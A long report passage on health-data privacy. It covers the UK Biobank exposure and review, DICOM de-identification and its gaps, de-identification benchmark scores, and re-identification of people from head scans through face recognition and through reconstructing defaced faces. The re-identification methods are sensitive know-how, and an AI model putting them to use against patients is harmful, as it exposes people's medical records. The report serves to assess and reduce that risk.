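The committee's figures show how much data had left before the platform became compulsory:

| Who holds or held a copy | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Institutions allowed to download before August 2024 | 1,500 |
| Institutions that had not confirmed deletion | 700 |
| Institutions with exemptions from the 2024 restriction | 200 |
| Projects still entitled to downloaded data in April 2026 | 1,200 |

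The last of those 1,200 projects should end by April 2027. An unknown number of institutions may also have taken participant-level data off the platform against the rules. UK Biobank is checking the platform's logs back to mid-2024 to find them, though the logs may be incomplete.

In *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, the campaign group medConfidential concludes from these figures that about half of UK Biobank's customers never confirm deletion. If the 700 are all among the 1,500, the share could be even higher among institutions that should have confirmed by now, because those with current projects don't have to delete anything yet. But an institution that has not sent a confirmation may still have deleted the data.

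UK Biobank can't inspect a university's servers remotely, so without an audit it can't verify a university's confirmation that it has deleted the data. The contract allows such audits, and the committee now wants UK Biobank to carry them out where the risk is greatest.

### Leaks through public code

Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and most researchers put it on GitHub, a public website for sharing software. Some uploaded participant data along with the code, and anyone could then copy the data.

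Luc Rocher, who studies re-identification at the University of Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that UK Biobank data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year. medConfidential puts the number of incidents above 500 and says UK Biobank privately admits this. *The Guardian* had investigated the leaks in the weeks before the data was offered for sale. In the editorial *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, Rocher and Morley (2026) accused the organisation of playing down the exposure. By coincidence, it is dated 14 April, the day the anonymous email arrived.

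medConfidential's main objection to the committee's review is that its terms of reference excluded these leaks. The terms don't name any exclusions, but they confine the review to the Xianyu incident and its direct and indirect causes. The committee did discuss GitHub in its section on future risks. It called the problem one of careless researchers, but did not say how many leaks there had been, what they contained or how many volunteers they affected. A volunteer who read the whole report would not learn that there had been hundreds. medConfidential is right about this omission, and it matters more than the wording of the terms.

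UK Biobank does not seem to have answered the objection directly. Its general position is that it pursues data posted on code websites, and that the lasting solution is to have fewer downloaded copies, since a researcher who holds no participant data can't upload any by accident. Having fewer copies is a sensible way to prevent new leaks, but does nothing about old ones. medConfidential goes further in its *reply to smc exchange* (2026), writing of the volunteers' data, "It has all leaked". The public evidence shows many leaks, but doesn't establish that all the data has leaked.

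The review was also less independent than some of its admirers suggested. Three of the five committee members were UK Biobank trustees, the other two sat on its Information Governance Committee, and UK Biobank's General Counsel served as secretary. Two members and the outside risk expert interviewed seven executives and two volunteers in a single day, and the report mentions no interviews with other staff. Charles Swanton, a cancer researcher who uses the data, nevertheless praised the committee for examining the whole chain of events, including UK Biobank's own failures. The report openly describes late communication and missing controls, but it gives much less information about the leaks that happened before April.

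### What the committee recommended

The board accepted all nine recommendations. UK Biobank should:

1. Report any incident to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours.
2. Be able to contact every volunteer on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of its security.
4. Review how it approves and supervises researchers, including the sanctions it can use.
5. Set up its own security team to look for misuse and exposed data.
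6. Get downloaded copies deleted, and audit the results.
7. Stop participant-level data from leaving the platform, first with a manual check and later an automated one.
8. Commission research into the risk of re-identification, together with other research resources.
9. Decide again how much risk of losing data the board will accept.

The eighth is the most surprising, because UK Biobank had been releasing data for 14 years and telling volunteers that re-identification was very unlikely. The committee wrote that research on the subject suffers from "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour". The committee wants the new work to consider rare diseases, remote postcodes, volunteers' social media posts and the latest AI models, including the possibility that a model trained on the data could reproduce it.

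The same report also says that UK Biobank knows of no volunteer who has been re-identified without their active cooperation, and expresses this as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years. This rate doesn't measure the risk of re-identification, because someone who privately identifies a neighbour or a customer has no reason to tell UK Biobank. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to attempt re-identification, for example by taking facts that an acquaintance or insurer might know about a sample of consenting volunteers and counting how many they could correctly find in the data.

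*The Guardian* re-identified one volunteer in the leaked data, with that volunteer's help. According to Rocher, this showed that two data points can be enough to find a person. UK Biobank discounts the case because the volunteer cooperated. But the volunteer only supplied the facts and confirmed the match, and a relative or employer who already knew those facts would not need to ask. One success shows that re-identification is possible, but not how many of the 500,000 volunteers someone could find this way.

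The committee's chair wrote in his covering letter that researchers receive no indirectly identifying information. This contradicts the body of the report, where the committee accepts that a motivated person could, with difficulty, re-identify a volunteer by combining public information with UK Biobank data, which is pseudonymised rather than anonymous.

### Few volunteers left

By 22 May, 276 volunteers had asked to withdraw. UK Biobank had confirmed 158 requests, 109 were pending and nine people had changed their minds. The confirmed withdrawals amount to about one in 2,700 of the 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact. Earlier press stories about Chinese researchers' access to the data had led to 166 withdrawals, and earlier stories about insurers had led to 31.

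These numbers are far smaller than the surge in NHS opt-outs in June 2021. UK Biobank's volunteers had chosen to take part in research, so they were probably more committed to it than the average patient. Withdrawing also took more effort. Staff first offered more information to many of the volunteers who asked to leave, then waited for them to confirm. Withdrawing also couldn't undo the exposure of data that had already been copied.

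### Seven months without access

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April at the government's request, stopped analyses that were still running, and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen it in early May. In July it was still planning the reopening, and Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced that it would happen in phases from September. Users were still asking for news in mid-September.

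UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets three conditions for restoring access. Outside experts must vouch for the platform's security, the public bodies that supply health records must approve, and each project and institution must have met its obligations, including deleting data from finished projects. A university may therefore have to track down old datasets across several departments before its current researchers can use the platform again.

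The first condition seems to have been met by 22 October, when Collins wrote that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met the requirements. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, said on 13 November that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. On 26 November the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to hear about the "staged reopening" but gave no date. By early December there was no public sign that anyone had regained access.

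Even then, researchers won't be able to export results at first. UK Biobank plans a manual output check with limited capacity, followed by the automated one. It had stopped accepting applications for new projects and hoped to resume in late 2026. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next data release in the first half of 2027.

The ICO also appears to have announced no outcome from either its inquiry or its criminal investigation. Its criminal investigators contacted UK Biobank on 29 April. They were looking into whether a third party had committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers unlawfully obtaining or disclosing personal data. UK Biobank stresses that it is not the subject of that investigation. It had answered the regulator's questions for the separate inquiry by 5 May.

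Nobody has quantified how much the closure has harmed research. Users told UK Biobank about threatened thesis deadlines, missed conference submissions and funded projects running out of time. Thomas said in June that work had "ground to a halt" for doctoral students and junior researchers. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, argued that restricting access does real harm, but that this is rarely visible because the harm consists of delayed discoveries. UK Biobank has waived storage charges during the closure and promised every project a six-month extension, but the closure has already lasted longer than that.

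Researchers who had moved all their work onto the platform, as UK Biobank had asked them to, could not carry on working, while those still entitled to downloaded copies could.

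## How are identifiers removed from scan files, and what gets missed?

UK Biobank had replaced names with codes before releasing the tables that were offered for sale on Xianyu. Replacing names is fairly easy in a table, where they are in a known column. In a scan file, a name can be in the header field meant for it, in a comment a technician typed, in a field that only the manufacturer understands, or in the image itself.

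### Cleaning the header

According to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, a DICOM header may contain any of more than 4,500 standard fields. For each one, someone has to decide whether it could identify the patient and whether software needs it to read the image. The DICOM standard settles most of these decisions in advance with a "basic confidentiality profile". The current edition, DICOM (2026), lists hundreds of fields, each with an instruction such as delete, blank, or replace with a dummy value. A hospital can add options that keep or clean some of the information that the basic profile deletes.

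Here is part of the header of Joan Pritchard's chest CT, cleaned with options that keep her age, shifted dates, tidied descriptions and harmless manufacturer fields:

| Field | Original | Basic profile | Joan's cleaned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | Joan Pritchard | blank or dummy | blank |
| Patient ID | 4471902 | blank or dummy | P-08813 |
| Patient's age | 71 | delete | 71 |
| Study date | 4 March 2025 | blank or dummy | 26 January 2025 |
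| Study description | "CT chest PE, Pritchard" | delete | "CT chest PE" |
| Scan's unique number | the hospital's number | new number | new number |
| Manufacturer's private fields | various | delete | known safe ones only |
| Slope and intercept | 1 and −1,024 | no change | 1 and −1,024 |

The software has to replace the scan's unique number because the hospital's archive stores that number next to Joan's name. It must use the same replacement in every file that refers to the scan, or the slices will no longer be grouped as one scan.

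Manufacturers use private fields for settings that the standard doesn't yet cover. Researchers need some of these settings, but the fields can also contain patient details, which makes them harder to clean. A hospital can keep the fields that a reliable list marks as safe. Clunie, Flanders and colleagues (2023) warn in *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* that some manufacturers also pack text and numbers together in large undocumented blocks. The hospital may have to discard these blocks, even if some analysis software then stops working properly.

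A tool can clean every field in the table and still leave Joan's name in the file. If a hospital once corrected her name, the header may hold the old value in a separate record of changes. The file may also include a thumbnail made before someone blacked out the writing on the main image. Folder and file names can also contain identifiers. *QICOM* (2026), an open-source imaging tool, applies the basic profile but keeps the original folder and file names unless the user chooses otherwise, and warns the user about this. According to the DICOM standard, following the profile does not guarantee that all identifying information is removed.

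### Why hospitals don't delete everything

A nearly empty header would protect patients' privacy best, but it would be of little use to researchers. TCIA, a large public archive of cancer scans, asks hospitals not to use the de-identification built into their own image archives, because it usually deletes information that researchers need.

Shifting Joan's dates by 37 days kept her 107-day gap intact, but the hospital needs a different shift for each patient. If it used 37 days for everyone, anyone who knew one patient's true scan date could work out all the others. TCIA has the hospital create a table of codes and date shifts that never leaves the site.

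A hospital can instead round dates, as DICOM suggests, for example to the first of the month. This hides exact intervals but can distort research that depends on them. If a patient is scanned on 28 March and returns on 2 April, rounding changes the gap from five days to 31. A model built to predict returns within 30 days would then be trained on data that wrongly shows the patient did not return in that time.

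Interpreting some scans also requires facts about the patient's body. In a positron emission tomography (PET) scan, doctors inject a radioactive tracer and measure how much of it tissue takes up. The usual measure of uptake depends on body weight and the time since the injection. The DICOM standard therefore has an option to keep age, sex, height and weight. According to the standard, these details narrow down who the patient could be.

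Scan settings seem less risky, and some are important to AI developers. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (Nikolov, Amorim and colleagues, 2025) lists pixel spacing and slice thickness among the key fields for CT and MRI. Developers also want the scanner's make and model, to check that their software works on different machines. But an unusual scanner can reveal the hospital, and therefore the town, where a scan was taken. Clunie and colleagues recommend keeping as much of this information as possible unless a hospital can show that it raises the risk above a limit set beforehand.

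*The RSNA Intracranial Aneurysm (RSNA-ICA) Dataset* (2026) follows roughly this approach, keeping scan settings, device information, age and sex. For a competition, its creators gave each image series its own patient code so that nobody could use the codes to link two series from the same person. The later research release includes group codes that link those series again.

### Comments and reports

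Technicians can type anything into some header fields, such as the study description. This field is often the only short explanation of what a scan shows, but it sometimes contains a patient's name or telephone number.

*BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* describes the cautious approach of removing every free-text field from the headers. A hospital that wants to keep the text can remove identifiers from it with pattern rules, which catch items such as dates and telephone numbers, or with a language model, which also uses the surrounding words. Both methods have trouble with names. Clunie and colleagues give the examples of a Dr Hand and a Mrs Leg, whose names a tool could mistake for body parts.

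The hospital can also search for the patient's known name, but only before it blanks the name field. The search has to allow for different forms, because the same name appears as "Pritchard^Joan" in a header and "Mrs Pritchard" in a report. It would miss a badly misspelled name, as well as a phrase such as "retired head of the village school", which contains no name but could identify Joan to anyone who lives there.

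### Writing in the picture

DICOM (2022) describes the basic profile as "extremely conservative", but notes that it leaves the pixels unchanged, including any burned-in text, unless the user adds another option. This matters most for ultrasound, because most ultrasound machines write the patient's name into the image.

A scan file's header can state whether the image contains burned-in text. *QICOM* can't detect such text, so it relies on this statement and refuses most images that lack it. This is risky because the statement can be wrong. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* reports that it was "routinely inaccurate" in the dataset's own files. The team also tried character recognition software, but decided it was too unreliable to use unchecked. They looked through every image by hand and masked text on 97 of them. For BRAX, two radiologists reviewed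 each X-ray.

Automated tools usually find the text in an image, read it, and then decide whether it identifies anyone. In *Exploring AI-based System Design for Pixel-level Protected Health Information Detection* (2025), Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues tested several combinations of tools at the drug company Bayer. They printed invented details on 1,000 medical images, 779 of which then carried a total of 1,550 identifiers. They got their best results by using one model to find the text and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to judge whether it identified anyone.

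The tools were scored by image and by identifier. An image counted as missed if a tool noticed none of its identifiers, and the best combination of tools missed an average of 0.4 of the 779 images. When each identifier was counted separately, the best combination missed about 30 of the 1,550, or 1.9%. The image score matters to a hospital that throws away every flagged image, and the identifier score matters to one that blacks out only what the tool found. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that several hospitals and research groups have used for this job, missed 268 images and 1,082 identifiers.

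*Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models* (Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on images with more realistic text, found that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 1% to 2% of identifiers. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, missed about 15%. The two more accurate models run on outside companies' servers. A hospital can avoid sending them its images by reading the text with its own software and sending only that text. This worked at least as well in this test, but any names in the text still go to the company. Small print caused some of the errors. One model read the date 20160730 as 28168730, which no longer looks like a date. All three models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

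Blacking out text can also cover anatomy. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) describes a method that removes the text and fills the gap with a reconstruction of the image. The result looks more natural, but the filled-in part is a guess, so a developer would need to know where it is.

### What a score of 99.93% counts

The largest public test of complete cleaning tools is the MIDI-B challenge, which the US National Cancer Institute and its partners ran in 2024. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers inserted invented names, dates and numbers into real scans that were already de-identified. The final test had 29,660 images from 322 patients. Ten teams completed it and scored from 97.91% to 99.93%.

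These scores don't count patients or images. They count actions, such as "shift this date" or "keep this field", and a mistake anywhere in a series of images counts once. Of the 581,265 actions, about 85% tested whether a tool had preserved useful information or kept the file valid. Only 5,816, or 1%, required it to remove specified text from a field, and just 15 concerned burned-in text. The overall score therefore says little about privacy:

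| Team | Overall score | Failed text removals, of 5,816 | Failed burned-in text removals, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02 | 99.93% | 142 | 11 |
| 05 | 99.91% | 103 | 0 |
| 08 | 99.68% | 1,338 | 0 |
| 07 | 97.91% | 245 | 8 |

The winning team failed on most of the burned-in text. Team 08 failed on 23% of the text removals and still scored above 99%. Most of its failures seem to have been in manufacturers' private fields, which don't necessarily contain a name. The ten teams each made between 0 and 45 errors in the category for names.

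When Pei and colleagues gave each type of action equal weight, the original winner's score fell to 92.39% and Team 05 came first with 99.79%. *A Hybrid AI-based and Rule-based Approach to DICOM De-identification* (Haghiri et al., 2025) describes Team 05's system, which combined fixed rules with character recognition and a language model used only on free text. The test had only 15 examples of text burned into images, too few to show much about how well any team handles it.

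Some tools deleted the wrong text or only part of a patient's name. In the description "BREAST^ROUTINE for MASS for 311-25-3722", one tool deleted the word "MASS", which a researcher would want, and left the number, which has the format of a US social security number. Another tool removed a patient's surname from an image but left the first name.

Real hospitals may get worse results because all the text was in English and many teams adjusted their rules to a practice set of the same kind as the test data.

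### From missed text to exposed patients

Suppose a group of hospitals plans to release a million ultrasound images, each with the patient's name printed on it. If the tool used to remove the names misses 1.9% of them, the rate in Truong and colleagues' first test, 19,000 images will still have a readable name.

A single image with a readable name can expose a patient, because it identifies everything else filed under that patient's code. The number of patients exposed therefore depends on whether the errors are concentrated in the same patients. If the tool fails on all five of a patient's images together, perhaps because one machine uses faint lettering, then 3,800 people are exposed. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five images come out clean is 0.981 to the fifth power, or about 91%, and the other 9%, some 18,300 people, are exposed.

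A hospital that knows where each machine prints the name should do much better than this, because it can blank that part of every image. But checking a sample won't reliably find the errors that remain. If 400 of the million images still show a name, someone who inspects 1,000 at random has about a two-in-three chance of missing all 400.

### Identification from the fields that remain

The details left in a perfectly cleaned record can still match only one person. This risk is usually measured by counting the people who share the record's age, sex and other known details. If *k* people share them, someone trying to pick out the right person has a 1 in *k* chance. Clunie and colleagues note that data holders commonly accept a risk of up to 0.09, or about 1 in 11, and sometimes lower the limit to 0.05 for sensitive data.

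A collection the size of Stanford's, with 19,402 patients, would include about 160 women aged 71 if half the patients were women and their ages were spread evenly over 60 years. If one in twenty of these women had a pacemaker, eight would remain, and the risk for Joan would be 1 in 8, which is above both limits. Her return to hospital after 107 days would almost certainly make her unique.

The hospital could give ages in five-year bands, which would enlarge the group from eight women to about 40. This would not help much if the data still included the exact interval between visits, because few of those 40 women will have come back at all, and probably only one after 107 days. Deleting Joan's sex from the header would also do little if the scan itself shows it.

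A rare diagnosis can single out a patient even without the other details. If a disease affects one person in 50,000, a collection of scans from 19,402 people would contain fewer than one case on average. Unless the hospital specialises in that disease, a patient who has it is probably the only one in the collection.

A patient can be unique in the collection without being identified. Clunie and colleagues argue that the group of people who match a patient's details should normally be counted in the whole population, because other women of 71 with pacemakers live nearby and were never scanned at this hospital. To identify Joan from her record, a stranger would need a register of such people, and hardly anyone has one. Clunie and colleagues also cite an attempt to identify patients through social media that produced few matches, none very certain.

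This reassurance doesn't apply to an insurer that knows Joan is in the collection, because it can ignore everyone who wasn't scanned. That leaves the eight women in the data, or just Joan once the insurer looks up the date she returned.

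## Can a person be recognised from a head scan?

Suppose Joan Pritchard returned to hospital on 19 June after falling and hitting her head, and had a head CT. The hospital could clean every field in the header and still send the developer an image of her face, because a head scan covers the skin as well as the brain. Free software can turn the scan into a picture that resembles a photograph.

### From scan to face

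A CT or MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of cubes called voxels, each with a brightness value. Software finds the face by locating the boundary between air and skin. This is easy in CT, where air has a value of about −1,000 Hounsfield units and soft tissue is close to 0, so a surface drawn through every point at −500 follows the skin. MRI has no fixed scale, so the software must set a dividing value for each scan.

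*Changing the face of neuroimaging research* (Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital and research centre, made pictures of people's heads from their scans. Their program chose the value separating the head from the air around it and deleted loose specks outside the head. In some MRI scans the nose wraps around to the back of the image, and the program returned it to the front. It then turned the boundary between head and air into a surface, lit it from various directions and saved 81 pictures of each head.

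The face in these pictures is bald and grey. Its shape is slightly off because the person was lying down with padding pressed against the ears. But the features keep their relative sizes, which face recognition software relies on. The software converts each face into a set of measurements, compares them with those of every face in a gallery, and ranks the gallery from best match to worst. The best match can be the wrong person, and always is if the right person isn't in the gallery.

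Scans with thicker slices capture less facial detail. *Reproducibility of Facial Information in Three-Dimensional Reconstructed Head Images* describes tests in which software matched every face from head CTs with 2 mm slices, but fewer than 60% with slices of 8 mm or more. The tests compared rendered faces with each other rather than with photographs, so the percentages don't apply to a real attack, though thicker slices would probably still make matching harder.

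### Matching scans to photographs

The experiment that made this problem widely discussed also came from the Mayo Clinic. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019) photographed 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89 who had had a head MRI in the previous three months. They took each person's picture from five slightly different angles. They then loaded the faces rendered from the scans into Microsoft Azure, a commercial service, and submitted the photographs to match against them. Azure ranked the right scan first for 70 people (83%) and in the top five for 80 (95%). Random guessing would have got about one person right. An earlier test on CT scans, with software from 2008, had a success rate of 27.5%.

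When the team repeated the test in 2021 with 157 people and a newer version of Azure, the rate rose to 97%. Microsoft has since begun to restrict access to its face recognition services. *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues, 2025) tested free, open-source alternatives on 182 people, and the best ranked the right scan first for up to 59% of them. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 92% to 98% for commercial systems on the same 182 people.

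The conditions in all these tests favoured the software. The researchers took the photographs themselves, indoors, with people facing the camera, and everyone they photographed had a scan in the gallery. They also started with a known face and looked for its scan. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, this is notably easier than starting with an unknown scan and searching for the person among everyone in the world. An insurer that knows Joan is in a collection would face the easier task, although it might have only a holiday snapshot of her.

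In *Re-identification of anonymised MRI head images with publicly available software*, Steeg, Bohrer and colleagues (2024) tested whether a public website could identify people from their head scans. They scanned four members of their own team in Giessen, Germany, all of whom had photographs online. A colleague with no training in radiology or image computing used a free program to render the faces from the scans, then uploaded them to FaceCheck.ID, which searches more than 800 million images. The site identified two of the four people, one as the first of 74 suggestions and the other as the fourth of 71. Each attempt took ten minutes at most.

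Four people are too few to give a reliable success rate, since two successes out of four are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The team had also chosen people who were easy to find online. An attacker would have had to work out which of the 71 suggestions was right, and the site repeatedly returned celebrities such as Boris Becker. When the team added each person's real hairstyle to the rendering, the site found all four, but an attacker who didn't know the person would have to guess the hairstyle. The experiment does show that a non-specialist can sometimes get from an unnamed MRI scan to the person's photograph on the web using only free tools.

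### Removing or replacing the face

Defacing tools line up a scan with a standard head on which the face is marked, then blank the voxels in that area. Two popular tools, mri_deface and pydeface, often leave the eyes. A third, fsl_deface, comes from UK Biobank's image processing and removes the ears as well as the face.

The Mayo team's tool, mri_reface, replaces the face instead of removing it. The team averaged the scans of 177 people to make a standard face, which the tool fits onto each head and adjusts to match the scan's brightness. It also replaces the ears and cleans the part of the image showing air around the head, where movement during an MRI can leave a faint outline of the eyes or nose.

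In their 2021 test, Schwarz and colleagues measured how often Azure could still match the 157 volunteers. They also acted as a skilled attacker, who fills the hole in a defaced scan with an average face so that the software again sees a complete head:

| Treatment of the scan | Matched as released | Matched after filling the hole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | no hole to fill |
| mri_deface | 10% | 33% |
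| pydeface | 10% | 38% |
| fsl_deface | 3% | 28% |
| mri_reface (2021 version) | 30% | no hole to fill |

Against a skilled attacker, replacing the face was then no better than the best method of removing it. A later version of the replacement tool, mri_reface, did much better. *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection* (Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues, 2025) tested 207 people. Azure matched 98.1% of them from intact scans, 11.6% after MiDeFace, a newer removal tool, and 8.2% after mri_reface. The last figure means 17 correct matches, where guessing would produce about one. The team that makes mri_reface produced this result, so an independent test would be useful.

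Many hospitals check defaced scans only by eye. This catches gross failures, which are rare with a good tool. *A generalisable head MRI defacing pipeline* (2025) reports that 2,564 of 2,566 clinical scans passed such an inspection. But a visual check can't show whether software could still match what remains to a person. Defacing also leaves the brain in place, and *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) cites a test in which software matched people by their brain features 66% to 73% of the time after defacing.

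### What defacing costs

Software built to analyse a whole head can fail when the face has been removed from the scan. *Removing facial features from structural MRI images biases visual quality assessment* cites a comparison in which automated analyses failed on 19% of defaced scans and 2% of intact ones.

When the analysis does run, brain measurements usually change little. Schwarz and colleagues found that every tool they tested in 2021 changed the measured total brain volume by less than 1% on average. The largest random errors came after using fsl_deface, in the frontal pole, just behind the forehead. Scanning the same person twice in a row added more random variation than any of the tools did.

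AI models seem to be more sensitive to the choice of tool. In *Balancing privacy and performance*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran three tools on MRI and CT scans from 600 people, then gave the results to models that outline brain structures, interpret tumour scans or draft reports on emergency head CTs. One tool, QuickShear, cuts off everything in front of a flat plane between the brain and the face. It failed quality checks on 14% to 19% of scans and reduced the overlap between the models' outlines and an expert's by up to 9% on a standard measure. The replacement tool never failed, and the models' accuracy stayed within 3% to 5% of their accuracy on the original scans. Wang and colleagues advise developers to train and test models on scans that have already been processed, and data holders to state which tool and version they used.

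Replacement relies on a standard face, which may not fit everyone. Russell, Rafii and colleagues (2026), in *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans*, checked this in adults with Down syndrome, whose faces and skulls differ from the average. Brain measurements barely changed in the 37 people they analysed. The tool altered some brain tissue in two other people's scans, but the researchers could correct this by changing a setting. So someone has to check the output, even from a good tool. *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* describes how a large Alzheimer's imaging study chose mri_reface from four finalists, mainly because it was the only one that left the brain untouched in every test scan.

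Some developers need scans that include the face, such as those working on broken jaws or sinus disease. The face can also help predict features of other parts of the body. In *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used facial voxels in head MRIs to predict the density of muscles elsewhere in the body. Their predictions of shin muscle density were statistically significant with intact scans, but not after any of the defacing methods they tried.

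### Putting the face back

Unlike filling the gap with an average face, a generative model can use the shape of the remaining head to estimate the missing face. Gao and colleagues trained diffusion models, a type of AI commonly used to generate images, on scans of 180 people. The models then generated faces for the defaced scans of 484 other people, 469 of them from a different dataset. The generated faces were closer to the real ones than an average face was.

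This shows that defaced scans still contain information about the face, but it is a weak test of whether someone can be identified. A drawn face can be closer to Joan's than the average face is and still look more like thousands of other women. The distance between two surfaces also doesn't measure how often recognition software would pick the right person.

Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the problem. A data holder could share only the brain portion of each scan, along with measurements of the rest of the head taken beforehand, but this limits what researchers can study. Or it could share intact scans and rely on strict rules for their use. UK Biobank's users had also agreed to strict rules, so its experience is a warning about the second option.

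Replacing a face seems harder to undo than removing it. *Red Teaming mri_reface* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster whose co-authors include Schwarz, describes three attacks on 469 scans. In the most advanced attack, the team ran mri_reface again to find which voxels it had replaced, removed them, and redrew the face with a diffusion model trained for the purpose. The redrawn faces looked realistic but were no closer to the real ones than a population average was. An attacker can't easily tell where the false face ends, and mri_reface replaces a larger area than most other tools remove. However, the team could test only the attacks it thought of. The 8.2% match rate for an earlier version also suggests that something recognisable can survive replacement, even if no one tries to reconstruct the face.

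### Why the size of the gallery matters

The Mayo galleries held at most 207 people, but an attacker who doesn't know who took part in a study has to consider everyone who might have. No dataset has both scans and photographs of enough people to test a search that large, so Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024) simulated one in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*.

Researchers gave each imaginary person 1,000 random numbers to stand for a face, and made a distorted copy of each set to stand for the defaced scan. A program then matched every copy to the nearest original. They adjusted the distortion until the program was right about 10% of the time among 157 people, as in the Mayo test of pydeface. They then kept the distortion fixed and added people, up to 865,000, roughly the number of adults aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area. To represent an attacker who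 fills in the missing face, they repeated the exercise with less distortion, starting from a match rate of 38%.

Comparing each result with random guessing gives a fuller picture than the success rate alone. Among 157 candidates, a guess is right 0.64% of the time, so a success rate of 9.6% is 15 times better:

| Candidates | Defaced scan: correct | Compared with guessing | Hole filled: correct | Compared with guessing |
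|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 (Mayo volunteers) | 9.6% | 15 times | 37.6% | 59 times |
| 6,500 (Black women aged 25–29) | 0.8% | 52 times | 8.6% | 560 times |
| 70,000 (women aged 25–29) | 0.2% | 140 times | 2.4% | 1,700 times |
| 423,000 (women aged 20–49) | 0.05% | 210 times | 0.9% | 3,800 times |
| 865,000 (adults aged 20–49) | 0.03% | 260 times | 0.6% | 5,200 times |

The success rate falls as the number of candidates grows because each additional person is another possible lookalike. At 0.03%, an attacker would name the wrong person more than 3,000 times for each correct answer. But the scan still contains the same amount of information about identity, so its advantage over guessing increases with more candidates. An attacker who can shorten the list by other means regains the higher success rate.

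The details released with a scan often narrow the list of people it could belong to. Jwa and colleagues used census figures in five-year age bands, but brain imaging datasets typically give exact ages. If the 6,500 women in the band were spread evenly across the five years, an exact age would leave 1,300 candidates. Based on the trend in the simulation, the success rate would then be about 2% for a defaced scan and 16% if the removed part of the face were filled in.

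An insurer that knows Joan is in the collection can shorten the list further. A collection the size of Stanford's would include about 160 women of her age, about as many people as the Mayo test had. If the scans were intact, the insurer would have a very good chance of finding hers with a decent photograph, though probably somewhat worse than the Mayo figures suggest. Mayo's volunteers were men and women from their thirties to their nineties, who are easier to tell apart than 160 women of 71.

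Another weakness of the simulation is that it treats all defaced scans as equally hard to match. In the real test, Azure detected a face in only 20 of the 157 scans defaced with pydeface, and it matched 16 of those. The other 137 never entered the gallery, so Azure could not match them. In a large population, a small group of patients whose scans were badly defaced may therefore have a much higher risk than 0.03%, while most have almost none from this attack. A hospital could find many of the badly defaced scans by running face detection software before release.

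Steeg and colleagues contrast the simulation's 0.6% with their own success in a gallery a thousand times larger, and suggest that the real-world risk is higher than people had assumed. The comparison is unfair because the simulation used defaced scans and theirs were intact. When they defaced the scans of the two people the website had found, it no longer found either, as the simulation would predict.

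### What brain imaging experts think

Pernet and colleagues produced their consensus to help researchers and data protection lawyers decide how to share brain data. They collected 22 lists of data types from experts and merged them into 34 types, from raw scans to summary tables. The experts then scored each type from 1 to 5 for re-identification and again for "singling out". Singling out here means telling one person's data apart from everyone else's, including by matching it across datasets. The European Data Protection Board's 2026 guidelines use the term more narrowly. Groups of seven, four and five people then met online to discuss the scores and agree on changes.

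The results fall into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Someone could probably put a name to the data | 1 | Intact anatomical MRI or CT |
| Distinctive | The data is particular to one person but hard to connect to a name | 20 | Defaced MRI or CT, maps of brain connections |
| Low likelihood | Little chance of either | 13 | Maps of brain activity during a task, basic diffusion scans |

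The paper concludes that 38% to 67% of the data types could be shared with minimal restrictions, judging by the data alone. The lower figure covers the 13 types in the low-likelihood class. The higher one adds 10 distinctive types with a borderline score of 3 for singling out. Defaced head scans, which many imaging developers would most like to have, scored 4, so neither figure includes them. Both figures count types of data, so they don't measure what share of the scans in a hospital archive could be released.

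The scores are opinions, and Pernet and colleagues warn that a low score is not evidence of zero risk. Most of the 26 authors are neuroimaging researchers, whose field depends on shared data, and Jwa is one of them. They know the data well, but specialists in breaking privacy protections might have scored it differently. The invitation also included the lead author's sample scores, which were 5 for intact MRI and 2 for defaced MRI. In the first round, 20 experts gave defaced scans a median of 3. One of the small groups later lowered the re-identification score from 3 to 2, reasoning that it applied to people without visible abnormalities and to scans with the face removed rather than blurred. That reasoning is sensible, but it would have been better to collect the first scores without showing an example.

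The restriction to normal-looking brains matters more to hospitals. It allows for common psychiatric conditions but excludes people with tumours, strokes or visible skull abnormalities, who are often the patients AI developers want to study. Pernet and colleagues say their scores don't apply directly to such patients. The experts also assumed that someone had already removed all identifying text and did not score the ages and diagnoses that usually accompany a scan.

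### Is the risk low or rising?

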